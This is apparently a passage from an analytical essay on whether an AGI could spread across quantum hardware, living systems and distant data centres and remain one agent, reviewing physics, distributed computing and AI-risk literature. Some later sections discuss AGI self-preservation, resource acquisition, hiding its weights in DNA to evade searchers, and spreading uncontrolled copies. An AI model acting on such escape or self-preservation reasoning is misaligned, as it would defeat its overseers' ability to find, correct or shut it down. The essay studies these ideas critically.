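The no-cloning theorem applies only to unknown quantum states. Anyone with the recipe for a state can make another one. A quantum program is a list of operations that fits in an ordinary text file, and in most quantum neural networks the learned parameters are ordinary numbers that control those operations. An AGI could send these files to a thousand quantum computers and start the program on each. It couldn't copy a computation halfway through, but it could wait for the computation to finish and save the results as ordinary bits. No-cloning would limit its spread only if something essential to it could not be written down, and everything essential to today's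 AI models can be.

An AGI would most likely run on ordinary chips and send certain problems to a quantum computer. In *Ecology of Intelligence* (2019), the physicist Frank Wilczek similarly describes quantum processing as a module that machines could plug in if it proved useful. He added that anyone waiting for quantum computing to create a singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was "misguided", because it would take decades or even centuries. Error correction has improved a great deal since 2019, but that doesn't increase Grover's speed-up or loosen Holevo's bound.

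### Quantum processes in nature

In the other reading, the AGI runs in natural quantum processes. Leventov's essay counts some quantum systems as agents, but being an agent doesn't make a system a computer that an AGI could use. Most discussion of natural quantum computing concerns the brain, because some scientists think it happens there.

In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how long a superposition could last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. For the neuron to be in a superposition of firing and not firing, all those ions would have to be on both sides at once. Other ions and water molecules constantly collide with them, and one collision is enough to reveal which side they are on, which ends the superposition. Tegmark calculated that it would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain's processes take a thousandth of a second or more,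 at least 10¹⁷ times as long.

He also examined a theory by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff that consciousness comes from quantum computation in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. He estimated about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules.

Hameroff replied in 2002 with Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński. They objected that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition. He used a disturbance travelling along the tube, but their theory involves much smaller shifts in the shape of the tube's proteins. With this and other corrections, his method gave a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also pointed out that his formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists normally find, and suggested that ordered water around the tubes might make the superpositions last even longer.

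The reply shows that how long a superposition lasts depends heavily on what is in superposition, so Tegmark's figure isn't a limit on everything in the brain. The reply is weaker as a case for quantum thought, because a tenth of a millisecond is still shorter than a nerve impulse and the extra protection is a hypothesis. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that the brain might instead use the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which interact very weakly with their surroundings. Superpositions of these nuclei might last much longer, but nobody has shown that the brain computes with them.

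Even if one of these proposals is right, an AGI would gain little from it, because quantum computation in a brain would serve that brain. To run there, the AGI would need to set chosen qubits to chosen states, make particular pairs interact in a particular order, and read out the results. Lasers and electric fields do this in Helios, whereas molecules in a leaf or a brain interact with whichever others they happen to meet. The AGI would also need memory that lasts long enough to produce a 500-token answer, and a state that disappears after 10⁻⁴ seconds can't provide that without continual error correction. Error correction requires repeated measurements of the right groups of qubits and a supply of fresh qubits, and no known natural system provides these.

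Some solids can hold quantum states for a long time. In 2015, Manjin Zhong and colleagues reported that europium nuclei in a crystal had held a quantum state for about six hours. But they had grown the crystal for research, cooled it to two degrees above absolute zero, put it in a carefully chosen magnetic field, and repeatedly corrected the nuclei with radio pulses. An AGI would have to build a machine around the material, as it would with sand.

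### Cold and dark

In a 2018 Wall Street Journal column described by the space blog Centauri Dreams, Wilczek also speculated that an advanced quantum intelligence, or "quintelligence", would work best where it is cold and dark. He offered this as a possible reason why we have not noticed any aliens. The most advanced ones may be computing quietly between the stars and want to be left alone. He also thought that fast thinkers would keep their hardware small, since light travels only about an inch between the steps of a 10-gigahertz computer.

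Many superconducting qubits need to be kept cold because the gap between their two states is only about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ joules. The typical energy of random thermal motion is kT, which at room temperature is over 1,000 times that gap, so heat would constantly knock the qubit from one state to the other. Engineers therefore cool these chips to about 0.02 kelvins, where kT is a twelfth of the gap. Deep space, at 2.7 kelvins, is more than a hundred times warmer than that, so chips there would still need a refrigerator, though it would have much less cooling to do.

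Wilczek's suggestion is speculative, and one reader of the blog objected that a civilisation consists of many individuals, any of whom might decide to use the stars' energy instead. But Wilczek's physical point still counts against a quantum version of Bach's planetary mind. The Earth's surface averages about 288 kelvins, and forests and bodies are warm, wet and full of colliding molecules. An AGI could build cold or empty chambers for quantum computers here, as people do, and connect them to ordinary computers by ordinary cables. But the qubits would have to be sealed off from the life around them, whereas Bach's AGI merges with that life.

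## Distance, delay and agreement in one intelligence spread over many places

An AGI that used data centres, quantum computers and living tissue together would be in many places at once. To form one mind, its parts would have to exchange signals, and no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond. Light in an optical fibre typically moves at 70% of that speed, according to *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A signal would take about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away along the surface, even if the cable followed the shortest route. A chip running at one gigahertz completes 100 million cycles in that time.

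### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A hundred 1-gigabit links instead of one would cut the time to send the example model from 1.1 hours to 40 seconds, but the first bit would still take 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth.

By a rule of thumb that Sandberg cites, internet users' bandwidth grows by about 50% a year. Another ten years of growth at that rate would let connections carry almost 60 times as much data, but the first bit would arrive no sooner. In an earlier paper, *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Sandberg cites a saying among network engineers that money can solve bandwidth problems but not latency, because the speed of light is fixed.

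Latency matters most when each step of a task needs the result of the step before, as in a language model. It does little harm to a large file transfer.

### One model on several continents

The example model passes each token through its layers in order, and it has to finish one token before it can start the next. Suppose it has 60 layers, about as many as some current models of its size. (We assumed 100 for the forest.)

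Engineers can split such a model within its layers or between them. In tensor parallelism, every machine holds a slice of every layer, and the machines must combine their partial results, usually twice per layer, before they can continue. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next machine.

| Arrangement | Exchanges per token | Time for each | Delay per token | Delay for a 500-token answer |
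|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer shared between opposite sides of the Earth | 120 | 100 milliseconds | 12 seconds | 100 minutes |
| Ten blocks of six layers in different places | 10 | 50 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds | About 4 minutes |
| Every layer shared within one data centre | 120 | 10 microseconds | 1.2 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds |

These figures leave out calculation time. The 12 seconds is a minimum because it assumes both sides send their results at the same moment. With ten blocks, the results cross nine gaps and the finished token then returns to the first block, for a total of ten crossings.

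A planet-wide model would therefore use blocks of layers, and the machines would have little to send because each can keep its own record of the earlier text. For a model the size of GPT-3, the results that pass between blocks come to about 24 kilobytes per token (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*). A modest 100-megabit connection can send that in 2 milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from distance.

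### Models that already run across the internet

*Petals* (2022) introduced a system in which a user's computer finds a chain of other people's machines that together hold all of a model's layers. The system ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026).

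Borzunov and colleagues tested how the network affects this system's speed by dividing BLOOM among three servers and simulating worse connections. With a fast link and a round trip of under 5 milliseconds, the system generated 1.71 tokens a second. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth lowered this only to 1.66, but also raising the round trip to 100 milliseconds lowered it to 1.23. The longer round trip added 0.21 seconds per token. This is close to the 0.2 seconds we would expect, since the data makes four hops of 50 milliseconds each, from the user to the first server, on to the second and third, and back to the user.

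Each extra stop adds delay. Dividing the model between twelve smaller virtual servers lengthened the round trip and cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens a second. *Parallax* (2025), a later system, favours arrangements with fewer stops for this reason. In a real trial with 14 servers in Europe and North America, BLOOM generated 0.83 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about ten minutes.

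Long chains of machines are also more likely to break. In a test with a smaller model on four servers, Borzunov and colleagues made one transmission in a hundred fail. Writing 128 tokens takes 512 transmissions, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.6%. A system that started again after every failure slowed from 17.1 tokens a second to 0.18. The team's own system slowed less, from 11.4 to 3.38, because the user's computer kept a record of what it had sent and could bring a replacement server up to date.

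In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem with newer hardware. They divided a 60-layer model between three machines and had it process 32 requests at once. Passing results to the next machine took 10 milliseconds inside a data centre, but 58 milliseconds when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, which was more than half of the total running time. Limited bandwidth probably caused most of this delay. The slower of the two links needed about 44 milliseconds to carry the 416 kilobytes of results for the 32 requests.

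Their system, BloomBee, puts more layers on fewer machines and compresses the data without losing any of it. It also splits the requests into small groups, so a machine can work on one group while the results for another are being sent. It handled up to 1.76 times as many tokens per second as earlier systems and cut the average delay by up to 43%. Chen and colleagues mainly aim for throughput, the total work done per second, for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large sets of documents.

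An AGI could benefit from this too. If its ten blocks worked on a thousand answers at once, each at half a second per token, it would write 2,000 tokens a second in total, though it would still write each answer slowly.

Speculative decoding can speed up a single answer. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes only one trip through the chain. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) estimates the communication time this saves per token as

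(N − 1) × t × (k − 1) / k

where N is the number of machines, t is the delay on each link and k is the average number of tokens accepted per round. With ten machines, 50-millisecond links and four accepted tokens, it saves about 0.34 seconds out of 0.45. (The formula leaves out the trip back to the first machine.)

Sending the guesses also takes time, and Chen and colleagues found that over slow links the extra data could make speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. BloomBee therefore discards unpromising guesses before sending them. *WANSpec* (2026) applies speculative decoding across a wide-area network, using sites that can run only smaller models. Speculative decoding saves time only when the small model's guesses are accurate, and they will probably be least accurate on the difficult problems for which an AGI most needs the large model.

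### Amdahl's law

Adding machines helps only with work that they can do at the same time. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the gain. If a share p of the work can be divided between n machines and the rest has to happen one step after another, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

For example, if 95% of the work can be divided among 1,000 machines, the speedup is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6 times. Even a million machines could not raise it above 20, because the other 5% would take as long as before.

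The formula ignores communication time, which can make the work much slower. Sandberg's 2018 paper gives the example of adding a list of numbers. A thousand or so machines can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds, since each round halves the number of totals still to combine. If the machines had to send totals across the planet in every round, the job would take a second. One chip doing a billion additions a second would finish in about a microsecond.

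A planet-wide AGI should therefore divide its work into large, separate pieces. One site could study chemistry while another wrote software, and they could compare results once an hour. The AGI would gain nothing by splitting the steps of a single chain of reasoning between sites.

### Training in separate places

Training is easier to spread out, because copies of a model can learn from different texts in different places. The difficulty is combining what the copies have learned, which ordinary distributed training does after every step. Sending a set of updates as large as the example model over a 10-gigabit link would take 400 seconds. If each training step took ten seconds, the machines would spend almost 98% of their time waiting.

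DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, combines the copies much less often. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it as a method for "islands" of computers with poor connections between them. Each island trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. After a fixed number of steps, the islands calculate, for every parameter,

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θₘ)

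where M is the number of islands, θ_old is the parameter's value when they last synchronised and θₘ is its value on island m now. Suppose a parameter was 1.00 and two islands have changed it to 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so Δ is 0.15. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.85. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as a direction to move in and also takes account of the directions from earlier rounds, which gives better models. All the islands then continue from the new value.

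If the copies synchronised every 500 steps, they would spend about 7% of their time waiting instead of 98%. But they would drift apart between synchronisations, which can make the combined model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small test with two machines. Synchronising every 512 steps instead of every 128 cut the data sent from 94 GB to 23.6 GB, but perplexity worsened from 35.35 to 36.37, compared with 34.13 for ordinary training. The paper's own variant sent 6.7 GB and reached a perplexity of 35.48.

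In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines in North America, Europe and Asia. It reported that the machines spent about 83% of their time computing when spread across all three continents and 96% when all were in the United States.

DiLoCo's islands still had to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026), removed this requirement. A central program collects parameters from whichever islands are ready, merges them and sends back the result while the islands keep training. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. A single synchronised group did useful work 58% of the time, even though it could carry on without the failed machines. Using eight islands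 raised this to 88%, and the finished models scored about the same on tests. The team ran the experiments on thousands of real chips, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the method would work for the example model.

An AGI could use such methods to spread new skills around the world within minutes or hours. But until the copies merged, each would know things the others did not.

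### Why distant parts cannot share one up-to-date state

Douillard and colleagues deliberately let the islands disagree so that training would not have to stop. They compare this choice with the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved two years later. The theorem is about three properties that we might want in a system spread over several machines:

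- Consistency: anyone who asks for a piece of data gets its latest value.
- Availability: every working machine answers every request.
- Partition tolerance: the system keeps working when messages between its parts get lost.

By the CAP theorem, no system can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of broken connections all at once. Suppose an AGI has one part in Norway and another in New Zealand, and they share a bank balance of $1,000. An earthquake cuts the cable between them, and a supplier asks the New Zealand part for $1,000. If that part pays, the Norwegian part may be spending the same money, and the balance is no longer consistent. If it waits until someone repairs the cable, it isn't available. The proof of the theorem uses essentially the same reasoning. Since cables do break, the designer of a real system has to choose whether to give up consistency or availability when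 that happens.

A milder version of the problem remains when the cable works. The Norwegian part's information about New Zealand is always almost 100 milliseconds old. The two parts can be sure of agreeing on the balance only if each checks with the other before changing it. In Douillard and colleagues' system, each part instead keeps a list, called a vector clock, of its own step count and the latest count it has received from every other part. The list shows how old the part's information is, but doesn't make it current.

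When the parts have to agree, they can use a protocol such as Paxos or Raft. One machine acts as leader and proposes a decision, which becomes final once a majority has accepted it. Any two majorities have at least one machine in common, so two contradictory decisions can't both become final. Each decision takes at least one round trip, because the leader has to send the proposal and wait for replies. A round trip between opposite sides of the Earth takes about 200 milliseconds, so the AGI could make about five decisions a second if each depended on the one before.

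This limit is less strict than it sounds, because one round of messages can settle thousands of unrelated decisions and a majority doesn't have to include the most distant machine. If three of five sites were around the North Atlantic, they could agree in less than 100 milliseconds, and the other two would receive the result a little later.

The limit is stricter if the AGI can't trust all its machines. Paxos and Raft can tolerate machines that stop working, but not machines that send false messages. An AGI running on other people's computers would have to allow for owners tampering with them. Protocols that tolerate false messages need at least 3f + 1 machines to cope with f bad ones, so coping with ten would take 31. They also usually need more rounds of messages, and each round adds to the delay.

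### The comparison with a brain

None of this rules out a planet-wide mind, because human brains have delays too, and we still think of each person as one mind. Signals take between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds to travel from one part of the brain to another, according to Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* Optical fibre carries a signal to the other side of the Earth in about the time the slower nerve fibres take to carry one between parts of the brain.

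Bandwidth wouldn't be an obstacle either. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. If each carried 100 bits a second, a generous guess, they would carry 20 gigabits a second in total. The newest undersea cables carry hundreds of terabits a second, at least 10,000 times as much.

Sandberg estimated in 1999 that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 km across before delays began to slow it down. He reasoned that the human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 km in 100 milliseconds. The Earth is well within this limit, and Bach doesn't expect his planetary mind to be fast anyway.

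But a planet-wide mind could not be integrated at the speed of its own local parts. Sandberg compares systems using the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per cycle)

which tells us how many cycles a part goes through while a signal crosses the whole. For a brain, he takes a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a cycle of a thousandth of a second, which gives a ratio of 1. A computer chip had a ratio of about 0.01 or less in 1999. He gives about 3 for the internet, but this seems to assume that its parts also have cycles of a thousandth of a second. With gigahertz chips on opposite sides of the Earth, the ratio is about 100 million.

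Counting chip cycles may exaggerate the problem, since one cycle isn't a thought. Suppose a copy of the example model in one data centre takes 6 milliseconds per token, most of it spent fetching parameters from memory. It would write about 16 tokens while a signal travelled to the far side of the Earth. Two distant copies could keep up with each other about as well as two people on a satellite phone.

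Faster hardware would make the copies harder to synchronize. If the local copies became a thousand times faster, each would write 16,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, before its first word reached the other. By Sandberg's reasoning, a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person could be only 30 km across before delays slowed it, and one that thought a million times faster would have to fit into 30 metres. An AGI could span the planet or think far faster than people do, but it couldn't do both as a single closely integrated mind.

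### Sandberg's very large minds

Sandberg's 1999 paper is about "Jupiter brains", imaginary computers the size of planets. The later blog post works out how large such a computer could be if all its parts had to stay in step. A signal must cross the whole computer within one cycle, so the radius can be at most half the distance light travels in that time.

| Time per cycle | Largest radius that stays in step |
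|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 cm |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km, a little less than the Earth's radius |

If a part also needs a reply within the cycle, these distances halve.

Slowing a computer down could help its parts stay in step, and would also let it grow, because slower parts can give off much less heat. Sandberg considers a hypothetical kind of circuit whose heat output falls faster than its speed. At full speed, a solid ball of these circuits cooled only through its surface could have a radius of 470 metres. At about 3% of full speed, the circuits would produce a thousandth as much heat, and the radius could be 470 km. The ball would be 1,000 times as wide, but the largest region that could stay in step would be only about 32 times as wide. The larger ball could do far more computing in total, but it would be less unified because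 it would contain about 32,000 times as many separate regions.

Traffic would also be a problem if every part of a solid computer communicated with every other, because it would grow with the sixth power of the radius. Doubling the radius would give eight times as many parts and about 64 times as many communicating pairs. A very large mind would therefore have to keep most of its communication local.

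Sandberg's solution is to organise the mind in levels. Small, fast parts do most of the work on their own, and larger, slower levels step in to guide them. He points out that the brain already works like this. We often react to something several hundred milliseconds before we are conscious of it, and then believe we decided to react. Even patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of their brain surgically cut still experience themselves as one person. He conjectures that more levels would allow much larger minds that were still unified at the top.

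This is plausible, but it changes what being unified means. The top level would set general aims and learn what the fast parts had done only afterwards. In his 2018 paper, Sandberg makes a similar point about societies, where constitutions change slowly, laws faster and fashions faster still. He warns that if the levels become disconnected, the slow ones no longer have meaningful control over the fast ones. In the brain, the slowest level is perhaps a few hundred times slower than the fastest. The top level of a planet-wide AGI would be many millions of times slower than its chips, and nobody has shown that a mind can stay unified across such a gap.

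### Parts that run at very different speeds

These calculations assume that all the parts run at the same speed, but Bach's planetary mind includes animals and forests as well as chips. The forum essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* notes that the world's information network already combines electronics with human brains, which are more than a million times slower.

Suppose one part of an AGI takes a million times as long over a step as the rest. If a task sends a share s of its steps there and waits for each result, the average time per step, measured in fast steps, is

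(1 − s) + s × 1,000,000

If a step takes a million times longer on the slow part of the system than on the fast parts, sending one step in a million to the slow part doubles the time the task takes. Sending one in a thousand makes the task take about 1,000 times as long, so the fast parts are idle 99.9% of the time.

The fast parts could carry on without waiting, but they would then work with old information. Douillard and colleagues tested this with two kinds of chip. The slowest of their eight islands was naturally 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further variations of 10%.

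| Rule for merging | Time spent on useful work | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight islands | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Merge as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Merge when one is ready, after a short grace period for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The grace period worked because the slow islands were never far behind. It would not help a part that was a million times slower, because the others would take a million steps while it took one. The team's system also weights each island by the amount of text it has processed since the last update. An island that had processed a millionth as much text in steps of the same size would get a millionth of the weight, so the merged model would be almost the same without it.

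There would also be a practical incentive to leave slow parts out. Sandberg notes in his 2018 paper that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, which encourages designers of fast systems to have them communicate mainly with other fast systems.

A forest would be among the slowest parts. A wound signal takes eight hours to cross 30 metres of it. In that time, a copy of the example model in a data centre could write almost 5 million tokens, about as much text as 50 novels. The forest could still store information that rarely changed, such as a rule the AGI reviewed once a year. But nearly all the AGI's thinking would happen on chips, which could also store the rule in less than a microsecond.

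## Whether it would choose to spread and remain one agent

An AGI that could do so little thinking in a forest might have no reason to spread there. Two of the seven conditions are still open. The AGI must have a reason to spread, which depends on what it would want, and its parts must go on acting as one agent afterwards, which depends on whether they would all keep wanting the same thing.

### Different goals, similar means

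Suppose an AGI's only goal is to prove theorems. It will prove fewer if somebody switches it off and more if it has more chips, so it has reason to stay on and to get more chips. An AGI whose only goal was to design medicines would have reason to do the same. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of five such goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, better technology and more resources.

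We can make part of the argument precise by counting. Suppose an AGI must choose between two options. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets it choose between B and C. If we know nothing about its desires, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the second option is better in two cases out of three. If the second option offered 99 outcomes, it would be better in 99 cases out of 100. If being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on lets an AGI choose among many, most AGIs would stay on.

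The weakness is in deciding what counts as one outcome. The world could go on in a great many ways after a shutdown, and an AGI might care which of them happens. *The Veto Variable* cites a decision-theoretic analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that randomly chosen desires give an agent only a bias towards certain choices. He did not find a bias towards survival, and thought we should not give better than even odds that the agent would act to promote its own survival.

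Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the modest claim that power is useful for many goals from the much stronger claim that arguments about AI catastrophe depend on. He examines the leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concludes that none establishes the stronger claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. For example, a telescope is worth more than a bank to an AGI that only wants to map the stars. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and an AGI that could spread as Bach describes might be such an agent.

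Developers will shape an AGI's desires through training rather than choose them at random, and that training could make the AGI more or less willing to accept a shutdown.

Even the modest claim suggests that an AGI would probably want more chips and some backups, because most large projects need computing power and it could not finish any of them if its only copy were lost. But it wouldn't need many backups. If it had six, and each had a 10% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing all six that year would be one in a million. This gives an AGI a reason to keep copies in several places, but not to occupy every grain of sand.

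### The efficiency objection

Omohundro also expected AI systems to use their resources efficiently, and this counts against Bach's picture. An AGI that knew how to compute with soil or trees would presumably also know how to build better chips, and it could usually gain more by building them.

An AGI that wanted to use a hectare of forest for thinking would do better to replace the trees with solar panels than to run on the trees. Sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night in many places, so the hectare receives about 2 megawatts. Plants store roughly 1% of this, or 20 kilowatts, and use it to grow and stay alive. Solar panels that converted 20% of the light would supply 400 kilowatts, enough for 40 copies of the example model at 10 kilowatts each.

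The more likely danger to living things is therefore that an AGI would want their land, sunlight or materials. The world's AI data centres already draw very roughly 20 gigawatts. If an AGI doubled that power use every year, then after about 18 years it would need more power than solar panels covering all the land on Earth could supply. Growth would probably slow long before then, but farming would probably decline long before then too.

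In some cases, a medium would still be worth using as it is, such as when an AGI needed to hide. People looking for an AGI would search data centres, and few would think to search a freezer full of DNA. Each base pair can hold two bits, so the example model would take 2 trillion base pairs, weighing about two billionths of a gram. A practical store would need many copies of each fragment, with labels to show the fragments' order, but could still weigh less than a grain of sand.

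Survival is another reason it might spread to DNA. An electromagnetic pulse that destroyed the world's chips would leave DNA intact, and DNA can last for thousands of years if it stays cold and dry. But a disaster that destroyed every chip would also destroy the machines that could read the DNA.

An AGI might also want to sense or control living things, which would require acting on them directly. It could give crops a simple genetic circuit that changed the colour of their leaves when a disease arrived. It might also be able to steer animals. *The Control Problem*, a forum essay by the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen, describes how the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* gets from rats into cats. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cat urine and approach it, and the parasite reproduces in the cat that eats them. The parasite doesn't need to control how the rat walks, because the rat's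 brain does that. An AGI could likewise leave most of the work to its host.

An AGI only needs to store itself in a medium to hide or survive there, and it only needs influence over an animal to steer it. It is hard to think of a case where running its computations in a forest would be worth the trouble.

### How copies could grow apart

Two copies of an AGI start out identical but don't stay that way. If one spends a year running a hospital and the other trading shares, they will remember different things. Their goals may also come to differ, because present neural networks don't store goals separately from knowledge, so training that teaches a network new facts can also change its priorities.

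Copies can also come into conflict even if none of them has changed. If an AGI's goal is to cure malaria, its copies share that goal, and any of them can let another finish the job. But if its goal is to keep itself running, each copy would try to keep a different instance running, and they would compete if only one chip were left. How well the copies cooperate therefore depends partly on whether the AGI's goals refer to the AGI itself.

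Distance alone is a small problem, because goals probably change over days or years, and copies that exchange messages in a fraction of a second have plenty of time to compare them. Differences in medium are a bigger problem. DiLoCo can merge copies because every parameter in one copy has a counterpart in the others, but a student that the AGI had trained in living tissue would have no matching parameters. The AGI could only watch the student's behavior and correct its mistakes, much as people do with one another.

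An AGI's goals drift further when the changes to them go in the same direction. Suppose each round of training changes the importance it gives to some goal by one percentage point. After 100 rounds, the total change is typically about 10 points if the direction is random, because most of the changes cancel out, and 100 points if they all go the same way. Natural selection is one process that could keep changing goals in the same direction.

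### Substrate-needs convergence

*Substrate Needs Convergence* introduces the theory that evolutionary pressure would push AGI towards expanding itself, and that AGI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things. The theory applies to machines that can maintain themselves without people. Forrest Landry developed it, and Ellen, whom he mentored, has done much to publicise it.

Such machines would be a population of parts, including chips, robots, factories and pieces of code. Parts wear out, so the machines would have to run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that make new ones. The parts would also vary as the system learned new code and altered its hardware. Some variants would have side effects that led to more parts like themselves. For instance, a piece of scheduling code might send slightly more electricity to the factories that make the chips it runs on.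 That code would become more common, even though nobody would have designed it to do that.

*The Control Problem* contrasts this with instrumental convergence, in which an AGI reasons its way to wanting more chips. In Landry's theory, the parts become better at causing their own production whether or not anything in the system wants this. People have to stay near room temperature, whereas making chips takes heat and chemicals that would kill us, so the Earth would become less habitable for us as it came to suit the machines.

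How fast a variant spreads depends on the size of its advantage and how quickly it is copied. Suppose a variant starts as one part in a million and multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest. It will make up half the population when 1.01ⁿ reaches a million, which takes about 1,390 generations. This is under four years for code that the system copies daily, and about 350 years for hardware that it replaces every three months. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection would wipe out ecosystems in less than 500 years. The essay gives reasons to expect selection to be fast, such as the speed of copying code, but no calculation. We made up the 1%, so our calculation shows only that such a figure is possible.

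The AGI could look for such variants and remove them. It wouldn't have to find them all. If it removed 2% in every generation, the variant's numbers would change by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, relative to the rest, and it would slowly die out. *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues, however, that the variants the AGI fails to detect will be the ones left to spread. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way.

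So the theory depends on how good an AGI's control could be. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarizes the theory in nine steps, the fifth of which is that preserving the AGI's goals takes more control than any system could have. In the comments, Ellen agreed that this step is the crux. Writing as Remmelt (2025), he argues in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* that an AGI controls things only through what it can sense, compute and act on, whereas evolution works through every physical effect its parts have. Adding parts to do the monitoring makes matters worse, because the new parts have effects too, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. With 1,000 parts, about 500,000 pairs could interact, and with 2,000, about 2 million could.

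Control doesn't usually require tracking everything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without following each molecule of air. An AGI that cared about living things could measure the temperature, the oxygen and the poisons in the water, and close factories if any of these became unsafe. *The Control Problem* anticipates this argument and calls it misleading, because meeting the machines' needs would also change countless other conditions that their controls could not cover.

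That is possible, but the theory makes the much stronger claim that some deadly change would always escape notice until it was too late, however capable the AGI was and however hard it looked. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* tries only to make the theory plausible, not to prove it. When a reader asked where the proof was, Ellen answered that people would first have to spend time understanding the shape of the argument. Until someone publishes a proof that others can check, the fifth step is a conjecture, and there is especially little support for the claim that the change would "always" escape notice.

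### Whether one coordinated system would escape

A reader of *The Control Problem* objected that the theory fails for a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals. The reader argued that a singleton that cared about people would see the danger and make sure that its own decisions, not selection, determined what happened on Earth.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich support part of this objection. They were responding to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that AI development meets the basic conditions for natural selection and that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets those conditions too, yet breeders choose which dogs reproduce and can make them tamer. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody is choosing. An AGI that planned its own development would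 be in the breeder's position, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason to think its selection would be blinder than ours.

They make an exception for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they reproduce without supervision and compete with one another. An AGI that scattered copies of itself over poorly guarded computers, out of contact with the original, would come close to this. The more media it entered and the less it could supervise its copies, the more feral they would be.

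Defenders of the theory reply that even a single system has parts that can compete. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares these parts to the cells of a body, which normally work together. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some escape and kill the body. The essay leaves open whether an AGI would be better or worse than a body at suppressing harmful parts.

The comparison supports the theory less than it first seems to. A blue whale has over a thousand times as many cells as a person but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often. Large animals have evolved better defences, so control can keep up with size. But they did so because whales that died young left fewer calves. A singleton would have no population of rivals in which better defences could evolve, so it would have to get its defences right by design.

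In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, another reader pointed out that people keep failure rates very low in complicated systems by using backups and spare capacity, and that greater intelligence should make this easier. Ellen agreed that this works in aircraft but noted that their software isn't constantly changing. Another defender of the theory brought up the door panel that blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight because workers hadn't bolted it in place. The accident shows that control sometimes fails, but a missing bolt doesn't cause factories to build more aircraft without bolts, and Landry's theory requires errors that spread because they are errors. Boudry and Friederich note that flying has become much safer over the decades.

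The same discussion contains another objection. If people can work out that an AGI would eventually become dangerous, an AGI that cared about people could work it out too, and would shut itself down first. Leaving people in charge of making its chips might be enough, since the theory covers only machines that can maintain themselves.

### Keeping goals fixed by error correction

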